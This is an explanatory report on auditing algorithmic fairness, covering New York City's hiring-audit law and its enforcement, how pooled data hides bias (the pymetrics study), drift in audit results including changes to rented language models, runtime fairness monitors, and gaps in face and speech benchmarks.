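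Auditors could narrow the range with data they already have. They know what the tool decided about each person whose demographic data is missing, so they could publish the selection rate for that group, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If the tool had selected 120 of the 250 people in the city's example, then at worst the other 130 would all be rejected Black applicants, and the range for the ratio would shrink from 0.51–1.27 to 0.63–1.10. An auditor still couldn't tell whether the true ratio was above or below 0.8.

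### How the city has enforced the law

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two about automated hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and carried out the HireVue audits that contained identical figures.

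DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the results were posted. DCWP had taken the companies' names from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the ACLU, so the comparison excludes employers that published no audit.

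DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better complaint handling and closer review of audits. However, Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

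Enforcement may be getting stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new data analysis division in 2026. But better enforcement would mainly produce more audits that follow the current rules, which allow auditors to pool data in ways that can hide discrimination.

### How pooling hides a disparity

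Suppose two employers use the same vendor's tool, each for one job, and an auditor combines their records.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Job 2 | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 500 of 800 (62.5%) | 1.04 |
| Both jobs | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) | 570 of 1,000 (57%) | 1.04 |

The tool puts Black applicants at a clear disadvantage for Job 1, but in the pooled figures they appear to do slightly better than white applicants. Job 1 has little effect on their average because 80% of them applied for Job 2, where the tool selected a larger share of applicants of both races. At the white selection rate for Job 1, the tool would have selected 30 more Black applicants. The first employer could post the pooled audit on its website and comply with the law.

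Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose one job has a selection rate of 60% and another has a rate of 20%, and within each job the rate is the same for Black and white applicants. If 80% of white applicants apply for the first job and 80% of Black applicants apply for the second, the pooled selection rates are 52% for white applicants and 28% for Black applicants. The pooled impact ratio is 0.54, although the ratio within each job is 1. A vendor could reasonably object if an auditor treated the pooled ratio as evidence against its tool.

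### The pymetrics records

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that pooling had this effect in practice. They obtained pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications made between December 2018 and December 2022 to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Their contract with pymetrics let the company remove confidential information before publication but not veto the findings. It also barred the researchers from sharing the data, so others can't easily check the analysis.

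Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as trust, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in that role from those of random people in its database. Applicants who scored at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as recommended. The models recommended 58% of applicants on average, and employers were likely to reject the rest without a person looking at their applications.

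In the pooled records, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, which is above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached a similar conclusion from aggregate figures.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to be plausibly due to chance. The second test uses

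z = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group being tested, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A z of at least 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For Job 1 in the example above, p is 570 ÷ 1,200, or 0.475, and z is about 3.9.

Testing hundreds of positions this way would produce some false alarms, so the researchers also applied a correction meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged positions. They excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. The table shows how many of the remaining positions had adverse impact against each group.

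| | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian applicants | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic applicants | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White applicants | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 39,986 applications from Black people, 26% of all the applications that Black people made. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of these applications.

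Grouping similar jobs together also hid adverse impact. Across computing and mathematical jobs, the aggregate ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 17% of individual positions showed adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors measure each position separately, and they criticise the New York example in which the auditor merges several employers' records.

A drawback of this approach is that a small employer may never have enough applicants for one position to produce a meaningful result, and pooling is the usual way to get a larger sample. An auditor could still benefit from the vendor's full records by analysing every position separately and publishing the spread of results, as Bommasani and colleagues did, instead of one average.

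The findings also show the value of testing after release. Adverse impact still appeared when real people applied, even though, according to the paper, pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model while building it. Researchers in a study funded by pymetrics had also confirmed that seven models were designed to avoid adverse impact during training.

Adverse impact can justify an investigation in the United States, but it doesn't prove that the employers broke the law, because an employer can defend a test that is necessary for the job. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't measure how good the applicants were or whether the games predicted performance, and they didn't know whom the employers hired. Their results come from one vendor's games and may not apply to tools that read CVs.

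### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also looked for a harm that no audit of a single employer could detect. When many employers use the same vendor, a person who does badly on its test may be rejected by all of them. Applicants to pymetrics' clients could take its games only once every 330 days, and every employer they applied to in that period received a score based on the same results. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model.

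Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. At pymetrics' average rejection rate of 42%, four independent decisions would all be rejections only about 3% of the time. This comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but even after allowing for that, the researchers found that more people were rejected for every position than independent decisions would produce, at every number of applications. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were rejected for all ten.

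The researchers compared this with Kline, Rose and Walters' field experiment with invented applicants, in which the companies' rejections overlapped only about as much as they would if each company had decided independently. The comparison is inexact because the experiment measured callbacks for entry-level jobs, and the researchers had to decide which of the invented CVs counted as the same person.

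To find out whether some people would fail everywhere, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. Since people don't apply for every job, the researchers also simulated people applying only for jobs that similar applicants had sought. It took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, it would have taken 10.

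People rejected everywhere could share a cultural characteristic even if they have no recorded one in common. Norms about trust and risk differ between societies, and a model trained on a company's current staff might learn to favor the norms of the place where most of those employees grew up. The pymetrics study didn't test for this, and its records would make that difficult.

### The groups in the records

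Only 46% of pymetrics' applicants had a recorded country, and about two-thirds of those were outside the United States, including roughly 221,000 in India, 110,000 in the United Kingdom and 68,000 in Australia. London was the most common city.

Applicants who reported their race chose from the US government's categories or "Other". Most applicants in India would have had to choose "Asian", along with people from China and the Philippines. An Aboriginal Australian had no obvious choice except "Other". Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the list may not have included the terms that best describe groups in an applicant's country.

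Combining different groups of people in one category can hide a disparity, just as combining different jobs can. Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 Hindi speakers, 40 of 100 Tamil speakers and 50 of 100 white applicants. If the Hindi and Tamil speakers are counted together as "Asian", their rate is 50%, the same as for white applicants, so the impact ratio is 1. Between the two language groups, it is 0.67. The adverse impact against Asian applicants in the 47 positions may likewise fall much more heavily on some Asian groups than on others.

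New York's audits have the same limitation, because the city's rules take their categories from the EEO-1, a form on which large US employers report the sex and race of their staff. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted to scrap the form in July 2026 (Morrissette, *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, 2026) and dropped the reporting requirement on December 8 (Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies*, 2026). The city may eventually have to write its own list of categories, which could include religion, language or caste.

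A longer list of racial categories would help only if applicants filled it in. About 60% of pymetrics' applicants had no recorded race, even though the form offered only a few broad categories. Some may have preferred not to answer, but others were never asked, because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask.

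## How long does an audit result stay true?

New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit for a year, but drift can make the result wrong well before then. The model may change, or its users may change while the model stays the same. The system's decisions may also affect the data it later receives.

### When nobody touches the model

Suppose a hiring tool advances 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, whatever their group. If half the applicants in each of two groups are qualified, the tool advances 50% of both, and the impact ratio is 1. Then a college that trained many of one group's applicants closes, and the next year only 30% of that group's applicants are qualified. The tool now advances 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38% of them, and the impact ratio falls to 0.76. The equal opportunity difference is still 0, because the tool advances 80% of qualified applicants in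 both groups.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that demographic parity can fail when the share of qualified people in a group changes, even if the tool doesn't. Measures based on error rates stay the same, provided that the features of the group's qualified and unqualified members are distributed as before. An auditor who sees only selection rates can't tell whether the tool or the applicants changed.

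*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) found a similar effect in property tax. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, bases each owner's tax bill on an estimate of the home's value. The county revalues a third of its area each year, so each estimate stays in force for about three years while house prices change. For a long time the county overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid a larger share of their home's value in tax.

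Liu measured this with a slope, which is 0 if the county values all homes at the same share of their sale price and negative if it overvalues the cheap ones. In the southern suburbs the slope was −0.46 in 2017. It shrank to −0.38 before the county changed any estimates, because prices rose fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods and began to catch up with the county's inflated estimates. An auditor would have recorded an improvement of almost a fifth, although the algorithm had not caused it.

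The county later introduced a machine learning model. It removed about half of the slope in Chicago in 2021 but made no detectable difference in the southern suburbs in 2023, partly because rising prices had already corrected some of the problem. Prices in the fastest-rising neighbourhoods stalled that year, so the new values there were too high. An auditor who had seen only one of these launches could easily have credited or blamed the model for changes in the housing market. Liu argues that auditors should repeat their tests when the market moves, rather than on fixed dates.

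Feedback is harder to study because it can take years. A lender that turns down more people from one group also gives that group fewer chances to build a repayment record. The group's credit scores may then fall, and the lender may turn down even more of its members. *FairSense* (2025) describes a simulated lending system in which a feedback loop widened the gap between two groups until the system violated demographic parity. The simulation doesn't show how often this happens with real lenders.

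### When someone updates the model

Engineers usually respond to drift by updating the model, but the update can also change how fair the model is. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used US veterans' hospital records from 2013 to build models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then tested the models on each quarter's records from 2014 to 2023. The whole dataset covered about 1.74 million operations.

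The researchers left one version of each model unchanged and updated another whenever its predicted risks stopped matching outcomes across all patients. Fairness gaps between men and women, and between Black and white patients, drifted in both versions. During periods of drift, the updates restored fairness in some cases and widened the gaps in others. The updates were designed to keep predictions accurate for the average patient, and 91% of the patients were men.

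Davis and colleagues at least knew when their models had changed. A company that rents a language model from a provider may not. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two kinds of change:

- **Version drift:** the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it runs the model, for example by altering its safety filters or default settings.
- **Product drift:** the provider replaces the model behind the name, redirects requests to another model, or withdraws the model.

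In one example of version drift, Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, with a new safety filter but the same underlying model. Google caused product drift on October 8, when it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in a changelog, but a customer couldn't have learned of it from the model's responses.

### A startup audit repeated over 13 months

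To find out how much such changes matter, Facchini ran the same audit three times, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Each model read a short startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how many euros to offer. The main pitch was for an AI tool that teaches languages.

The founder's name signalled gender and one of six origins: white American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. The founder had studied either at an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or at a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). The 36 names and six universities made 216 founders. For each pitch, each model judged every founder 25 times, which took 5,400 calls. The full study, with models from five providers, took 248,400 calls.

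Facchini focused on the extra money that founders from elite universities received because it was large enough to track. Facchini doesn't claim that preferring these founders is unfair, and an investor might defend it. The table shows the average premium in euros for the language tool, counting a refusal to invest as zero.

| Provider | Model in September 2025 | Premium | What happened to the model | Successor in September 2026 | Premium |
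|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 16,950 | Still available, but behaved differently | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24,987 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32,141 | Retired | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | 31,421 | Withdrawn from the service used for the audit | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75,055 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411 | 24,084 | Retired | Mistral Large 2512 | 19,691 |

The preference itself persisted, with founders from elite universities getting more money in all 16 runs of the language tool pitch, including two by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In October 2026 Facchini also tried pitches from five other industries. The premium for elite universities was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of six models and six pitches, and the three exceptions all involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

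The premium for founders from elite universities changed in size and form between two DeepSeek models. The older model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others and offered the ones it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but offered them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts offered to funded founders would have reported that the premium had shrunk by more than two-thirds.

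The choice of measure also mattered for Mistral. Its premium fell slightly in euros, though the drop could be due to chance. Measured in standard deviations of the model's offers, the premium more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51, because the new model's offers varied much less.

Facchini could retest only one of the four original models, GPT-4.1, under the same name. The prompts were identical. The model's elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. In 2025 it had also favoured French names over white American ones by 0.30 standard deviations, but a year later this advantage had disappeared.

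Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). No single change was significant after the strictest correction, so the evidence supports a change in the overall pattern but not in any particular effect. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite premium was almost the same, at 0.38. Facchini can't say what caused the change over the year. OpenAI might have altered how it ran GPT-4.1 or quietly replaced it, and the 2025 responses didn't include a record of which model had answered.

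An audit result may change substantially within five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations between September and October 2026, though the model's name stayed the same. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so the rise could be ordinary variation between runs.

The study also covers only one kind of decision, and Facchini settled on the main hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data. The comparisons between old and new models span a year, except for OpenAI's, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the new model from other changes. Only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium was significant after correcting for all these comparisons.

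Facchini also reviewed the contracts and documentation of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. The companies promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and none guaranteed in its contracts that a particular model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral each had a policy of six months' notice but gave three months for the models in the study. GPT-4.1 is due to shut down on January 14, 2027.

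A company can avoid much of this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, since it then decides when the model changes. For rented models, Facchini recommends that companies record which model answered each request and repeat the audit whenever the provider announces a retirement or a redirect. But providers often don't announce version drift, so a company that waits for an announcement may miss it. Auditors could also test a provider's successive models for the same bias, so their evidence doesn't depend on a single model.

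### Auditing again after an update

Small samples can distort a comparison of audits from before and after an update. Auditors often report the size of a gap without its direction, so a 3-point gap counts the same whichever group is ahead. Even if two groups have equal true rates, chance will put one ahead in almost any sample, and the auditor will record a gap.

Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, give an example with 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other. Under the old model, both groups have a rate of 50%, so the true gap is 0. The new model raises the smaller group's rate to 55%, so the true gap grows to 5 points. Chance inflates the old model's measured gap by 2.0 points on average but barely inflates the new model's, because chance rarely reverses a true gap of 5 points. On average, the auditor will therefore report an increase of only about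 3 points.

Averaging ten such audits makes the estimate vary less but leaves it centered on the wrong answer, so the auditor becomes more confident in that answer.

An audit's conclusions also depend on the method used to calculate the margin of error. In 2,000 simulated audits of selected update histories, Ceross and Zhu compared two standard methods on the same data. With one, the auditor reached 81 firm conclusions, 3 of them wrong. With the other, the auditor reached 419, of which 43 were wrong, including 13 where the auditor declared a reduction in the gap that hadn't happened. Ceross and Zhu also warn that a gap can shrink because the model has become worse for the group that was ahead, so auditors should report each group's rate as well as the gap.

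Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask how many records an auditor needs if the owner may keep changing the model. In their setup, the auditor gets a sample of cases labelled with the current model's decisions, plus a description of every model that the owner might switch to. The auditor estimates the current gap in selection rates and works out which of the possible replacements would preserve it. For a list of N possible replacements, a margin of error ε and a probability of failure δ, the number of records that is enough grows in proportion to

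(1 ÷ ε²) × log(8N ÷ δ)

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of records needed. Lengthening the list of possible replacements has a much smaller effect. With a 5% chance of failure, going from a thousand possible replacements to a million increases the number of records needed by less than 60%. But if the range of possible models is unlimited in a certain mathematical sense, no number of records is enough.

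An audit needs more records when the groups are unequal in size. In a related formula for infinitely many possible replacements, the number of records is proportional to 1 ÷ (α(1 − α)), where α is one group's share of the sample. If that share is 1% instead of 50%, the auditor needs about 25 times as many records.

Ajarra and Basu tested their method with 1,000 records from each of two standard datasets. The estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on a dataset of students' grades. They assume the owner tells the auditor which updates are possible. A company that rents a model usually couldn't tell the auditor this, because its provider doesn't say what the next model will be.

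### Checking after every decision

A company can measure fairness continuously instead of repeating an audit now and then. EU law requires some monitoring of high-risk systems after release, but Liu points out that it doesn't specify what should trigger a review.

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, designed a runtime monitor, which is software that measures a system's fairness while the system is in use. In their main example, the monitor tracks a bank's loan decisions. After each decision, it records the applicant's group and whether the bank granted the loan, then updates its estimate of the gap between the groups and the error bound around that estimate. This took less than a millisecond per decision in their experiments.

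The error bound shrinks as decisions accumulate. Suppose a bank has granted loans to 50% of 1,000 applicants from one group and 44% of 1,000 from another. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would put the true gap between about 2 and 10 percentage points. With the same rates and 10,000 applicants from each group, the interval would run from 4.6 to 7.4 points.

An ordinary interval is unsuitable for constant checking, though. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of being wrong each time, so a monitor that recalculates it after every decision will almost certainly be wrong at some point and may raise a false alarm. Henzinger and colleagues call such an interval "pointwise sound". They also offer "uniformly sound" monitors, whose intervals have, say, a 95% chance of all being right, including future ones. These intervals are wider, so the monitor takes longer to detect a real problem.

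An outside auditor may see less than the bank does. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) presents a monitor for someone who can see applicants' groups and the bank's decisions but not, for example, applicants' credit scores. The monitor relies on the process having settled into a stable pattern.

Both monitors rely on the bank's underlying rules staying the same, which seriously limits their ability to detect drift. If a bank treats two groups equally for 100,000 decisions and then has a 10-point gap for the next 10,000, the gap over the whole period is only about 0.9 points.

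A monitor can report how a bank has treated people so far, but no monitor can forecast future treatment without assuming something about how the bank might change. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, use the example of a coin that always lands tails until some unknown moment and always lands heads afterwards. Someone who has seen only tails can count the tosses so far, but can't say what the long-run average will be because they can't know whether the switch will ever come.

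### Adding up small gaps

Auditors can detect recent changes by dividing the decisions into windows, such as weeks, and checking each window separately. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a commercial monitoring tool, recalculates its bias measures for each window and sends an alert if the result is clearly outside an allowed range, as Narla explains in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). A windowed check may miss a moderate gap that persists, because the gap is not large enough in any single week to trigger an alert.

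A cumulative-sum monitor, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over time. The company chooses a gap that it will tolerate and a total at which the alarm goes off. After each window, the monitor calculates

new total = old total + gap − tolerated gap

and resets the total to 0 if it is negative. Suppose the tolerated gap is 0.05 and the alarm goes off at 0.10.

| Window | Gap | Excess over 0.05 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
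| 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The alarm goes off in the fourth window. A windowed check with a limit of 0.10 would never have raised an alarm, because the largest gap was 0.09. But a company that tolerates a gap of 0.05 will never get an alarm about a constant gap of 0.04, even if it lasts for years.

Small groups can also cause false alarms. Suppose a system selects half of each group in the long run, and each window contains 100 people from each group. If gaps are measured without regard to direction, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.056. This is more than the tolerated 0.05, so the total tends to rise and will eventually set off the alarm even though the system is fair. Keeping a separate total for each direction would reduce this problem, because chance gaps in opposite directions would partly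 cancel out.

Narla proposes a CUSUM (cumulative sum) monitor for models that a company has already tried to make fairer. The monitor adds up the amounts by which the gap in selection rates between groups exceeds 0.11, and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. Narla tested it on 21 pairs of models and datasets, including data on reoffending, loans, health and education. Narla first reduced the gap by setting different decision thresholds for different groups, then simulated drift after release by moving the gap 60% of the way back to its original size.

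In nine combinations, the alarm went off within two steps of the simulated release, because the adjustment had never brought the gap below 0.1. In five others, the gap was acceptable at first and the alarm went off seven or eight steps after the drift began. The remaining seven never set off the alarm. In one of these, the gap reached about 0.13 but didn't stay high long enough. At a constant 0.13, the monitor would need six windows to set off the alarm.

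This shows that the arithmetic works, but it is weak evidence about real use, because Narla chose the size and shape of the drift in advance and all five later alarms came from the same law school data.

Evidence from real use is scarce for monitoring in general. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring for fairness and other issues. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine included an evaluation in a live system.

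### The cost for small groups

Suppose a system selects 50% of most users but only 40% of a small group. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap with a test at the 5% significance level. If the comparison group is so large that its rate is practically certain, the number of people needed from the small group is about

(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6))² ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 194

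The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the group makes up 1% of users, the system has to make almost 20,000 decisions before the auditor has enough people from that group, and even then the auditor has a one-in-five chance of missing a 10-point gap. For a 5-point gap, the auditor needs about four times as many people, which takes roughly 78,000 decisions.

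An employer that makes 2,000 decisions a month would need almost ten months to collect data on 194 people from this group. By then the provider might have replaced the model, since the longest notice period Facchini found was six months. The auditor could combine data from the old and new models, but the result might not describe either one.

Rare outcomes make this even harder. Davis and colleagues had data on more than a million patients, but their comparison by race covered only Black and white patients because the other groups were too small. Their test period included 11,396 operations on Native American or Alaska Native patients, or about 290 a quarter. At the overall death rate of 1%, about three of these patients would die each quarter, so one death more or fewer would change the group's death rate by a third.

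An auditor who includes tiny groups can get meaningless results. Narla's test data on reoffending had seven Asian defendants and one Native American. One model's largest gap in error rates between groups was 1.0, the maximum possible, with these groups included, and 0.3 without them. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people, as Narla did in this check, makes the statistics more stable, but then the audit can't detect whether the system treats those people unfairly.

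An auditor could run experiments with invented people instead of waiting for real ones, as Facchini did to get 900 responses per origin group in every run. But each group had only six names, and repeating the test with those names doesn't show how the model would treat a seventh. Removing one name could change a group's measured advantage by as much as 0.19 standard deviations. In 13 of the 16 runs, removing one name turned at least one small advantage into a disadvantage or the reverse.

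Monitoring, like a one-off audit, covers only the groups that someone has chosen to record. Suppose an update raises a speech recogniser's error rate for Tamil speakers from 10% to 20%, and Tamil speakers are 5% of its users in India. If the company records only each user's country, the error rate for India rises from 10% to 10.5%. A monitor set to flag gaps of more than 5 points between countries would not raise an alarm, however many people that 5% represents.

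## Who and what do the test datasets leave out?

A benchmark can mismeasure how fairly a system treats its users, even if everyone agrees on what fairness means. Its makers may have left some of those users out of the sample, grouped together people whom the system treats very differently, or taken the "correct" answers from annotators who misunderstood the people they were labelling.

### A subgroup that nobody sampled

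Suppose a voice assistant fails on 2% of requests from group A. The benchmark also has 1,000 requests from group B, and the assistant fails on 40 of them, or 4%, so the gap looks like 2 percentage points. But all 1,000 came from city dwellers. Half of group B's real requests come from villages, where the assistant fails 20% of the time. Group B's true error rate is

0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12%

and the true gap is 10 points.

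Collecting more requests from the same cities wouldn't correct the underestimate. With 1,000 requests, a 95% confidence interval for group B's error rate runs from about 2.8% to 5.2%. With 10,000, it would run from about 3.6% to 4.4%, so the auditor would be more confident in an estimate that is a third of the true rate.

Auditors can correct wrong proportions by reweighting, which means counting each subgroup according to its share of real use instead of its share of the test. Suppose the benchmark had 950 city requests with 38 failures and 50 village requests with 10 failures. The raw error rate is 48 ÷ 1,000, or 4.8%. Giving each subgroup half the weight produces the right answer:

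0.5 × (38 ÷ 950) + 0.5 × (10 ÷ 50) = 12%

The estimate is unbiased, but with only 50 village requests, its confidence interval runs from about 6% to 18%. If the benchmark has no village requests, the village error rate is unknown, and reweighting the data cannot recover it. That rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so group B's overall rate could be anything from 2% to 52%. An auditor who reports 4% is assuming that the error rate is the same for villagers as for city dwellers.

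### Commercial face services on Indian faces

Gender Shades covered no Asian countries. *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya* (Jain and Parsheera, 2021) tested four commercial face services, from Microsoft, Amazon, Face++ and the Indian company FaceX, on Indian faces. Existing collections of Indian faces had too few people or too little variety, so the researchers built one from the Election Commission's public records, with the photograph, age and gender of 32,184 election candidates. The period they chose included a general election, so the candidates came from every constituency in the country.

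All four services mislabelled women's gender more often than men's. Face++ did worst, with an error rate of 14.68% for women. The services were also bad at guessing age, with failure rates from 14.3% to 42.2% even when the researchers accepted any answer within ten years of the truth. Microsoft's service failed to detect a face correctly in 3.17% of the photographs, or about 1,020 people. FaceX had a similar failure rate, even though it is an Indian service.

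Face++ seemed to have largely fixed this problem by 2018, when Raji and Buolamwini retested its product on the Gender Shades photographs. But in the Indian audit, published three years later, the product misclassified about one in seven women. Parsheera and Jain (2023), summarising their audit under the same title, say this was much higher than the service's error rate for women of other nationalities in earlier studies. They conclude that audit findings from one country don't transfer reliably to another. Part of the gap could come from differences between the photographs, since the Indian and African portraits weren't taken under the same conditions.

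Two other audits had similar results. *Two-Face* (2021) used a separate set of Indian portraits and found a gap between men and women of more than 10 points for Face++, less than 4 for Amazon and none for Microsoft. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues collected photographs of 6,579 cricketers from a sports website. They compared players from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, which they called the Global North, with players from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies. Face++ again did worst among the commercial services, with a gap between men and women of 10 points for the Global North players and 38.5 points for the others.

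Only 931 of the players in that dataset are women, including 187 from India and 39 from Bangladesh, so one mistake changes the error rate for Bangladeshi women by 2.6 percentage points. Cricketers are also mostly young, so the dataset underrepresents older people. The election records leave out people under 25, who cannot stand for India's parliament or a state assembly.

All these results are for old versions of the services. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would stop offering gender and age estimates, so new customers can no longer buy the features that were tested. Amazon and Face++ can update their models at any time, so an auditor would have to repeat the tests to find out how they perform on Indian faces now.

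### Conditions and faces that drop out

A benchmark can also leave out the conditions in which people use a system. *Two-Face* repeated its tests after altering the portraits, for instance by making them look like newspaper prints. On the clean Indian portraits, Amazon's service was almost equally accurate for men and women. On the newsprint versions, its accuracy for men was 58 points lower than for women. Face++, by contrast, was much less accurate for women. A police force that searches old newspaper photographs would learn little from an audit that used studio portraits.

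Automated cleaning can remove some of the people an auditor most needs to include. Dataset makers often run a face detector over the photographs they collect and discard those in which it finds no face. If detectors fail more often on some groups, the discarded photographs will include many of the hardest cases, and every service tested on the rest will look better than it is. For example, Jaiswal and colleagues used software to add face masks to their photographs, but the software couldn't find a face in some of them, so the masked set has 221 women from New Zealand instead of 232.

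*IndicFairFace* (2026) describes a collection of Indian faces intended for finding differences between regions of India. One automatic filter kept a face only if enough of its pixels fell within a range of colours that the software treats as skin. This is a sensible way to remove cartoons and bad crops, but if the range is too narrow, it could also remove people with very dark or very light skin. Dataset makers could check for this by looking through a sample of the rejected images.

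### Missing accents

Developers of speech recognisers rarely test them on a wide range of accents. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Connecting the Dots*, examined the technical reports for 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025. The reports list 61 evaluations on English speech, only 12 of which used a dataset designed to include different accents. Mainstream US English was always included. Even a varied dataset may contain little of each accent. VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches in the European Parliament, has 15 European accents of English, but they make up only 29 of its 1,800 transcribed hours.

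Metzger and colleagues then ran all 16 recognisers on eight datasets that the developers hadn't used. They measured the word error rate, which is

(S + D + I) ÷ N

Here S is the number of words the recogniser replaces with a different word, D is the number it leaves out, and I is the number it adds, compared with a human transcript of N words.

The accent gap in each dataset is the difference in error rate between a standard American or southern British accent and the accent with the highest average error rate. Averaged over the speech recognisers, the gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. Newer recognisers had significantly smaller gaps on only two of the eight datasets. On one of those two, the gap grew again with each of the latest releases until it was back at its average for the period.

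Newer recognisers were also not always better at handling these accents. In one test of English spoken by people whose first language was Nkore, which is spoken in Uganda, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than the earlier OpenAI recogniser. Meta had designed MMS to cover more languages, and none of the six datasets in its report was meant to test accents in English, so its developers could easily have missed the problem.

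Picking the accent with the worst results in every dataset makes the gaps larger than they would be for a typical accent. Some of the samples were also tiny. One dataset has only four speakers for each of six first languages, including Hindi. It has no unscripted American speech, so one of the researchers recorded a single sample for comparison.

A speaker's accent can also affect the answers of chatbots that accept speech, even when the chatbot understands every word. Whether an audit detects this depends on the task it uses. *VIBE* (2026) tested several models with recordings of real speakers. On one set of recordings, the bias score for accent averaged 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The models most affected by accent were largely the same on a second set of recordings.

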